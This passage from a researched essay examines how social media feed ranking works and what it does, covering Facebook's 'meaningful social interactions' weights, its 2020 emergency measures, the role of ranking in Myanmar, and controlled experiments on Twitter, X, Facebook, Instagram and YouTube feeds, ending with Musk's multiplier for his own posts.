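Trending was a small list beside the main feed. A much larger change began in late 2017, when Facebook's managers worried that people were commenting, liking and resharing less. Users were also writing fewer original posts. A data scientist later admitted that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why", though they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts by friends.

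The company responded with a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented it as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it, because research suggested that talking to friends was better for well-being than passively watching video. Staff memos also gave a business reason, a fear that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

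MSI gave each kind of interaction a number of points. Facebook judged its success by the total and arranged the feed to maximize it, using the kind of weighted sum described earlier.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 or 30 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

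In their accounts of the leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for an event reply, while Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives 15. A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different words or symbols. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, for example by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

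Suppose one post gets 100 likes, and another gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and five long comments calling its author a fool. Before any multiplier, the first post earns 100 points and the second earns 20 + 50 + 150 = 220, although fewer people responded to it. If all five comments came from strangers, they would earn only 9 points each, but the second post would still lead with 115 points. The formula counted a quarrel as a meaningful interaction because it ignored what people wrote.

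People chose these numbers, and did so quickly. The question in a December 2017 note was how to set the weights with rigorous research "in a little over one month". Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to estimate how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. The surveys showed that who responded to a post mattered more than how they responded, and that many users put little value on having their posts reshared. Yet a reshare with a few words added could earn 30 points. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company tested several versions before launch and that MSI was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares.

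MSI did much of what managers wanted. In tests in August 2018, the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But Facebook found that it was losing daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it instead used a mix of MSI and more video. When a weight reduced the number of users, staff could notice within months and change the rule country by country.

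### Anger in the feed

Complaints about what MSI rewarded began in the same year. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, told a Facebook official that the most divisive material was spreading best. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took him seriously. They found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments tended to get more clicks, and then found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and domains.

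Political parties adapted too. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and told the researchers that "you use what works". These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their negative posts. Clicks and hostile comments may also rise together because a subject is contentious. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

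Changes to the ranking are better evidence. One part of MSI, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people farther down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this part for political and health information reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea. But she wrote afterwards that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

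Facebook took longer to stop counting the angry reaction in its ranking. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the reaction's weight through the documents. In 2017 it counted as much as five likes, and a staff member warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and abuse. The weight fell to four likes in 2018. By 2019 data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and "toxic" political posts. Staff proposed different weights for different emotions, but Facebook dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero. According to one planning document, staff consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

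After Facebook's final cut to the weight of the "angry" reaction, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Staff changed other signals in the same round, including raising the weight of "love" and "sad" from 1.5 likes to two, so the cut may not explain the whole improvement. It seems Facebook could have made its feed somewhat calmer earlier with little or no loss of activity.

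The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objected that the five-point rule mostly promoted affection, since people used "love" far more often than "angry". In 2020 users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so at equal weights "love" contributed roughly 26 times as many points overall. But a feed ranks individual posts, and angry reactions may supply much of the score of a post that mainly angers people.

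The documents also show how poorly staff understood their own rule. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores, but half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top, so the demotion had no effect on the highest-scoring posts. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working".

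### The emergency measures of 2020

Before the US presidential election of November 2020, Facebook prepared temporary "break the glass" measures for a crisis. A few days after the vote, while President Trump was claiming fraud, staff told Zuckerberg that false stories about the election were spreading widely. He agreed to their proposal to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers. Employees said that CNN, *The New York Times* and NPR then became more visible, while partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*).

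At a staff meeting the following week, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent. In December Facebook confirmed to the press that it had stopped giving extra weight to publisher quality, the Deccan Herald reported.

Facebook used 63 such measures in its feed that year. Twelve appear in a leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Jackson (2024), who helped write the memo, describes in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* how several worked and when Facebook switched them off.

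| Measure | After the election | After 6 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that it was hateful or incited violence | Ended in early December | Restored |
| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | Ended on 30 November | Restored, then ended in late January |
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | Kept | Kept |

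In the first of these, a post that the software rated 40% likely to break the rules would lose 40% of its distribution. Facebook's staff found this very effective, but to catch most of the bad posts they had to act on weak predictions, and so demoted many harmless posts too. This gave the company an honest reason to treat the method as an emergency measure.

The measures were less effective against groups. Facebook banned the first "Stop the Steal" group on 5 November, when it had more than 360,000 members, and supporters moved to other groups. The company cut its daily limit on invitations from 100 per member to 30, but the groups still grew. An internal report found that 0.3% of members had sent 30% of the invitations, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021). Organisers also worded posts to evade the scanning software. Ordinary users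 with their own cause were working around Facebook's rules, so neither the company nor its software fully controlled the result.

Haugen and other former employees believed that Facebook had removed the safeguards too early. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, answered that the measures the company needed stayed in place well into February and that responsibility for the violence lay with the attackers and those who encouraged them. It is hard to say whether keeping every measure would have changed what happened at the Capitol, but when Zuckerberg approved a different weight, the news that millions of people saw changed within days. When the company withdrew it, the old ranking came back. The measures also overlapped with academics' experiments on Facebook during the election, which later complicated the results of those experiments.

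Another test that autumn shows that Facebook weighed the effect on use when it made such decisions in normal times. Staff asked users which posts were "bad for the world", trained software to predict the answers and demoted the posts it picked out. People saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted more posts but less strongly, which left more of the bad material in place without reducing use, and the company approved that version. A spokesman said Facebook never made a decision about News Feed solely because of its effect on time spent.

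### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army and police began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, killing thousands and driving more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) called for senior officers to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

A user who dislikes a feed can usually close the app, but the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar observed that for most users there "Facebook is the Internet". It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate and the company's response "slow and ineffective". The mission's chairman had spoken in March 2018 of social media's "determining role", as Time reported, but the mission's report left open how far posts had led to violence and asked for an independent investigation. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate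 speech for individual countries.

Much of the hatred came from the army. On 1 September 2017, during the killings, its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that "absolutely, our country has no Rohingya race". Three weeks later he posted that the "Bengali population exploded" and that aliens had tried to seize local people's land. The army had also used Facebook covertly for years to spread propaganda and false news, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by the Transcend Media Service. The state had been pushing the Rohingya out of national life since the 1960s, long before Facebook existed.

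Facebook paid the consultancy BSR to assess the platform's role in Myanmar. BSR did the work between May and September 2018 and kept editorial control. Its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) found that people seeking to incite violence had used the platform, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the result "anodyne". In its response, Facebook (2018) emphasised better enforcement and reported that it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year.

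Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the strongest accusation against the ranking software. Amnesty argues that Facebook failed to delete hateful posts, and that its feed, recommendations and other systems that decide what people see "proactively amplified" them. It says this happened because inflammatory posts kept people on the site and so earned advertising revenue. In one case, a post called a human rights defender a national traitor and repeatedly described him as Muslim. People shared it more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called for his death. The UN mission tried repeatedly to report the post to Facebook.

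Very few people at the company could have read these posts. In mid-2014 Facebook staff acknowledged that only one Burmese-speaking moderator, based in Dublin, was working on Myanmar. The company has never disclosed how many it had in 2017, though it claimed to have hired dozens more by mid-2018.

Facebook also had warnings. In July 2014 a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl in Mandalay. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. Activists contacted the company repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, and some told it in person at its California headquarters that it risked contributing to a genocide. In 2016 an internal study of extremism concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem".

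In Myanmar, Facebook's ranking software may have spread hateful posts because users protested against them. Activists there ran a campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", and Facebook released a set of stickers that users could place under hateful posts as a protest. An activist who promoted the campaign told Amnesty that the algorithm treated each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, so it showed the post to more people. This is one participant's account, but it fits how engagement ranking works. In December 2019, Facebook staff noted a similar problem with the "haha" reaction, which people in Myanmar took as an insult when it was used on a serious post. Facebook still gave "haha" the same weight as every other reaction.

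Amnesty's evidence about amplification is incomplete because the Facebook Papers it relies on are mostly about the platform in general, and many date from after 2017. Facebook introduced the MSI weights in January 2018, so they cannot have caused the violence of August 2017, though the feed already rewarded reactions, comments and shares. Measuring ranking's effect would require comparing what people in Myanmar saw with what a different feed would have shown them. A chronological feed would also have shown the general's posts to his followers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, declined to answer Amnesty's questions about the years before 2017 because of pending lawsuits. Ranking very likely spread some hateful posts farther, but nobody outside the company can say how much farther.

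### Harari's argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made Myanmar a central example in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks that also concerns how artificial intelligence will shape our future (Robinson, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*). Harari grants that people wrote the hateful posts. But the software could have recommended other things people in Myanmar posted, such as cooking lessons or sermons on compassion, and it recommended the hateful posts instead. A printing press copies whatever the printer gives it, whereas an editor decides what goes on the front page. Harari thinks Facebook's algorithms resembled the editor and made the editorial decisions that mattered.

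Like an editor, the software determined, post by post, what many people saw in 2017, and this affected how many people a post could harm. The description "the software only followed instructions" leaves this out. Facebook had too few Burmese readers on its staff to make those choices any other way. It had formally kept the right to override the software's choices but could hardly have known which ones to override.

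One objection to Harari is that Facebook's software had only as much discretion as the people who built it left to it. Officers and nationalist groups wrote the posts and spread them deliberately. Executives chose engagement as the goal and decided how many people to hire who could read Burmese. Activists told the company what was happening, and it did too little. Unlike an editor, the software could not refuse an order or ask what a story was for.

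Harari replies that nobody at Facebook chose hatred as the means. The engineers set engagement as the goal, and the software found by trial and error that outrage produced it. Haugen blames the company but agrees about its intention. *Age of the machines* (Jarvis, 2022) quotes her as saying that Facebook "didn't set out to do it" but made many individual choices for business reasons. The sticker campaign also supports Harari, since Facebook and the activists both wanted less hatred and the ranking may have increased it.

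The reply is strongest for the early years. A paper mill's owner may not know that his waste is killing fish downstream, but once the neighbours have shown him the fish, carrying on is a decision. Facebook had heard from activists since 2012, had seen the Mandalay riots and had its own study of extremism by 2016, all before the massacres. The reply also applies only to Facebook. The army chose to use hatred, and the software helped the army by ranking posts without regard to what they said.

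Harari is right that software made most of the individual decisions, and that some of their effects surprised the people who had set its goal. The software therefore had a large influence, but his examples do not show it keeping the arrangement in place, which is the other part of power. The unlimited scores came closest, because they cancelled some of the staff's corrections, but engineers could repair that design fault once they had found it. When staff asked for a lower weight on anger in 2019, or for a wider limit on chains of reshares in 2020, it was people at Facebook who refused.

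## 2021 to 2026: experiments on what feeds do to opinions and behaviour

Facebook's internal documents are poor evidence of how much the weights changed what people thought, though they are good evidence of who chose the weights. To measure the effect on opinions, researchers need to compare two groups of similar people who see different feeds. Dahl's example of the student and the threat relies on the same kind of comparison. Since 2021, researchers have published several such comparisons, some done with the companies and others without their help.

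### Twitter's control group

Twitter began ranking its main feed in 2016, but it left out a random 1% of its users worldwide. These people kept the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. The team came from Twitter and several universities, and it wanted to know whose tweets gained viewers from ranking. For a given set of tweets, the calculation was:

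amplification = (share of users reached with ranking ÷ share reached without it) − 1

If 10% of the control group and 15% of the ranked group see a party's tweets, the amplification is 0.15 ÷ 0.10 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%.

The team applied this to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking gave every major party a larger audience. In six of the countries, it helped the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. In Canada the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in Britain the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties, contrary to a common belief about engagement ranking.

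Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between a politician's party and that politician's own amplification on Twitter. This is compatible with greater amplification of right-wing parties as groups, because a party's reach counts each viewer once. Suppose ranking doubles the audience of every politician in two parties. If the members of one party all gain the same new viewers while the members of the other gain different ones, the second party's combined audience grows more.

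The results for news were less clear and depended partly on which of two independent sets of ratings the team used to sort American outlets by political bias. With one set, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the right gained slightly more than the left. With the other, the partisan left gained less than most other groups, and several of the differences disappeared.

Huszár and colleagues did not identify the cause, but suggested that parties may use Twitter differently. This is plausible, because a model that predicts replies and retweets will rank tweets that attract them higher, even if engineers never gave it politicians' party affiliations. Their figures probably understate the effect, because people in the control group still saw tweets that users with ranked feeds had passed on. Twitter had also used the comparison between the groups to improve the ranking that the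 experiment was measuring.

An average for a whole country can also hide differences between readers. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used volunteers' data and found that ranking made tweets by far-left friends about 22% more visible to 51 far-left participants. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%. Neither study measured whether seeing these tweets changed anyone's mind.

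### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) measured opinions in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, while a comparison group kept the usual ranking.

With the new feeds, users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on issues, or in affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

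The trial could detect a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. Its null result therefore makes a large effect over three months unlikely, but doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

Another of the 2020 trials removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Scimex, a science news service, reports that this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, but their polarisation did not change significantly.

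In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues criticised the chronological trial because Facebook had changed the comparison feed while the trial was running. They pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported the company's 63 emergency measures, which it introduced during the trial period of 24 September to 23 December 2020. Using a separate set of Meta's data on links to news sites, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% after election day and stayed low until March 2021.

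The trial had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency measures might explain part of this gap. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59.1. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1 ÷ 0.76). Ranking would then still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by about 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could be quite different, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the fall in views covered only part of the trial.

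Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results, and said they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original article said results might differ under another ranking system. This is a fair answer to the charge that the researchers claimed too much, but a weaker one to the charge of omission, since readers could not have known that the ranking system had changed halfway through the study.

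The criticism is mainly about what people saw, and it affects the finding on attitudes only indirectly. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed unusually clean, the trial cannot show whether Facebook's ordinary ranking would have polarised people more than the chronological feed did or made no difference.

The dispute also showed how much such research depends on the company. The project's independent observer had called the arrangement "independence by permission". Platforms do not register changes to their algorithms the way academics register their plans before an experiment. Bagchi and colleagues warned that a company could improve its algorithm when it knows researchers are watching. They did not claim that Meta had done so, and the company had another obvious reason to change its algorithm after the election.

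### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did not need X's permission for their experiment. In 2023 X (formerly Twitter, bought by Elon Musk in 2022) let every user choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following", so the researchers paid people to stay on one of them.

The polling company YouGov recruited active US users in July 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed and surveyed them before and after, an average of seven weeks apart. Of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey, 4,965 finished the second. About three quarters of participants had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure both the effect of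 switching the algorithm on and the effect of switching it off.

The first three columns of figures below cover the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed. The last column covers the 3,759 who began with the ranked feed and gives the difference between those who switched to the chronological feed and those who stayed. Differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
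|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That would take someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 55th, which is a modest change for one person but quite large for changing one app's setting for seven weeks. Switching it off moved the index by a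 statistically insignificant 0.02. The group that switched off was about three times as large, so a small sample can't explain why the researchers found no significant effect there.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side. The shift in views seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party identity may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

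To find out what the algorithm had shown people, the researchers asked them to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, and several hundred agreed. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and entertainment accounts' share from 42.4% to 51.6%. The balance between conservative and liberal posts changed less than the balance between news and activists. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32% to 33%, so the ranked feed still contained far more liberal posts than conservative ones, in a sample with about twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

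The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. Among users who began with the chronological feed and let the researchers see their accounts, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who kept the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for the accounts of conservative activists. A person who follows an activist from the "For you" feed will also see that activist in the "Following" feed, so when she turns the algorithm off, she still follows the accounts she found through it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change whom they followed.

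This may explain why the Meta trial found no effect on attitudes. The trial tested only what happens when people leave a ranked feed, and Facebook had been ranking posts for about a decade by then. If ranking had already influenced whom users followed and what they believed, three months of chronological order might not have undone it. But there is less to explain than it first appears, because the two trials agree on affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on it even when they switched the algorithm on. Their study still gives reason to doubt that feed algorithms have no political effects at all.

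The evidence for persistence is also indirect, because nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and later off. The researchers inferred what lasts by comparing two groups that had chosen their original feeds themselves. Users of the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who seek out a chronological feed may also differ in personality, which the surveys did not measure. The change in followed accounts was also fairly small, so opinions may also have lasted because people tend to keep them once formed.

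Even so, the asymmetry weakens a common defence of ranked feeds, that anyone who dislikes ranking can turn it off. X's users could turn it off, and the software then stopped ranking their posts. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right, this did not give them the feed they would have had if they had never used the algorithm.

Independent experts praised the trial but disagreed with some interpretations of its results. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which happened to be more conservative at that time and place. The same kind of ranking might push opinions in the other direction on another platform or in another country. The content data partly support him, since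 the average post in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes, but they do not rule out that someone at X had also adjusted the ranking for political reasons.

### Recommendations and habits on YouTube

The dispute about YouTube has been whether its recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos. Viewing histories cannot settle this, because a person who watches many far-right videos may have followed recommendations or sought them out. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of recommendations from that of viewers' own choices by using programs that logged in and watched videos as a person would.

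Four of these bots first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One always played the first video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The team did this for 125 histories and deliberately included 93 from viewers with mostly far-right news habits, although such histories made up about 1% of those collected.

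On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect.

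The conclusion depends on how they define a preference:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the bot watched

A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations offered. But if recommendations introduced her to a far-right channel two years earlier and she now visits it every morning, the formula counts those visits as her preference. The method measures what the recommender adds to a habit at the time of the test, but it cannot measure how much the recommender helped form that habit. The findings about followed accounts on X suggest that this earlier influence could matter.

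The experiment is still strong evidence against the popular claim that viewers who let YouTube choose drift steadily towards extremism, because the bots' videos became neither more nor less extreme as the bots kept watching. But the viewing histories date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube substantially changed its recommendations in 2019, so the results do not rule out such a drift under the earlier system.

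### What people click and what they say they want

Hosseinmardi and colleagues took what people watched as a sign of what they preferred. Engagement ranking rests on a similar assumption. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by asking people what they preferred.

In February 2023 the team recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. It collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. It mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

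The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. They also reported more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness and anger. The team had expected ranking to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a company wants its users to come back in a good mood.

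Users liked the ranked selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So for politics, at least, the algorithm held people's attention with tweets they said they would rather not see. In an earlier version of the study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Musk's account gained more from ranking than any other.

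Milli and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to rank by what people say they want. They built each person's timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had rated highest. These timelines were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. They showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the reader's opponents.

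This was a rough test because there were only twenty tweets to choose from. Some readers might welcome polite tweets from their opponents, but the pool may have contained few of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, timelines became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. But this adds a goal that readers did not ask for, and someone has to decide on it. A feed that follows users' considered wishes serves them better than one that follows their clicks, but it may not be better for public debate.

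### Feeds that outsiders reranked

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative to both the chronological feed and the company's own ranking on X. According to Gauthier and colleagues, a browser extension moved posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the ranked feed. The company did not take part. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report that ten days with less of this material changed affective polarisation by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale of how warmly people feel towards each party. Milli and colleagues add that people liked and shared posts as much as before.

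This result can be reconciled with that of Guess and colleagues, although one expert told Science Media Centre Spain that it directly challenged their work. A chronological order removes the effect of ranking but leaves the hostile posts from everyone a person follows, and in the Meta trial it also increased the amount of political content people saw. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of post and left the rest of the ranking alone. Ranking could therefore affect polarisation even though turning it off does not.

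Stray and colleagues then used the same technique in a much larger trial, with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Their extension randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of five algorithms that changed their feeds. Two of the algorithms ranked posts higher if they had qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third showed posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, a fourth showed political posts likely to interest both sides, and a fifth added news from credible sources.

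Together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The effect is slightly smaller than the Meta trial could have detected, so the two results do not conflict. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and about 20 seconds a day more on X. They reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

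The trial has weaknesses. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw the ordinary feeds there. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, the analysis covers only those who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, though the researchers found no significant difference between the people who dropped out and those who stayed. They found significant changes in three of the ten outcomes they tested. The effect on polarisation was small enough that a replication would be valuable.

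It matters for the question of power that researchers wrote these five rules. They chose what the feeds should favour, software applied their choice to millions of posts, and participants' feelings about the other party changed a little in the intended direction. Most engagement ranking changes opinions as a side effect, if at all, but here the researchers changed them on purpose. They could do this only because participants had agreed to install the extension. On the platforms' own apps, only the companies could have done the same.

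### What trials on individuals leave out

Trials of feeds change what a few thousand people see, while their friends, newspapers and politicians carry on as before. These trials can't measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Similarly, an experiment that gives a navigation app to one driver in a hundred can measure how many minutes the app saves those drivers, but not what happens to the back streets when every driver has it.

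Effects on a whole society could be larger than the trials suggest. Someone whose opinion changes may persuade her family, and people in the control group hear from people in the other group. Belén Laspra, a philosopher of science quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that about 21% of American adults say they use X, but they include many journalists and politicians, who carry what they read there into newspapers and parliaments. Effects could also be smaller, for example if an algorithm moves some people to the right and others to the left, and these shifts cancel out in an election.

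No experiment has yet changed the feed of an entire country and left a similar country's feed unchanged. Researchers can study whole networks with models, but the results depend on how well the models describe people. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses the chronological feed as a case. Gauthier and colleagues had found that this feed did not change individuals' polarisation, while the 2026 study finds that it consistently makes the debate as a whole less segregated. Both could be true, because people can mix more with the other side without feeling warmer towards it.

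Trials also leave out the effect of ranking on what people post. The chronological feed in an experiment contains posts by people who have learned what a ranked feed rewards. If ranking did make the Polish party more negative, as it told Facebook, its attacks would appear in both feeds, and comparing the feeds would miss that part of the effect. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them, partly because people would adapt their posts. That is reasonable, but their trial could not test it, because politicians would not rewrite their posts for a few thousand people using a browser extension.

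A trial also cannot identify who holds the power behind an effect it measures. On Dahl's measure, X's algorithm had an influence of about 5.5 percentage points on opinions about the Trump investigations. The number would be the same if an executive had ordered engineers to promote conservative activists, if a model had learned that such posts get more replies, or if activists had become skilled at writing for the algorithm. Huszár and colleagues found an advantage for the right in 2020, before Musk owned Twitter. This makes it less likely that he caused the whole effect, but it doesn't show how much of it he did cause. Telling these possibilities apart would require the code, the instructions given to engineers, or a record of how the feed changed when a particular person changed the rule.

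## 2022 to 2026: owners and users who change the ranking

There is evidence of an owner changing the ranking from one weekend in February 2023, a few months after Musk bought Twitter. Journalists learned what he had demanded of his engineers, users saw their feeds change, and the company later published some of its code. The episode supports the main alternative to the claim that power has moved to machines, which is that it has moved to the people who own them.

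### A multiplier for one account

During the Super Bowl, the American football final, Musk and President Joe Biden each posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's post got nearly 29 million views, and Musk's got about 9.1 million before he deleted it. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relies on unnamed sources and internal documents, describes what happened next. Musk flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area that night to question his staff, and his deputies warned the engineers that they would lose their jobs unless they fixed the problem. About 80 people worked on it. By Monday afternoon, new code was multiplying the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. The code also let his posts skip the usual filters and the limits that stop one account from flooding a feed.

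A factor of that size outweighs everything else in the scoring formula. In the earlier example, post A came first with a score of 0.11. Suppose the model gives one of Musk's posts only 0.001 because the reader almost never reacts to him. Multiplying by 1,000 raises that score to 1, which puts his post first. Staff called the factor a "power user multiplier", and it applied only to Musk. By Tuesday they had lowered it but not removed it.

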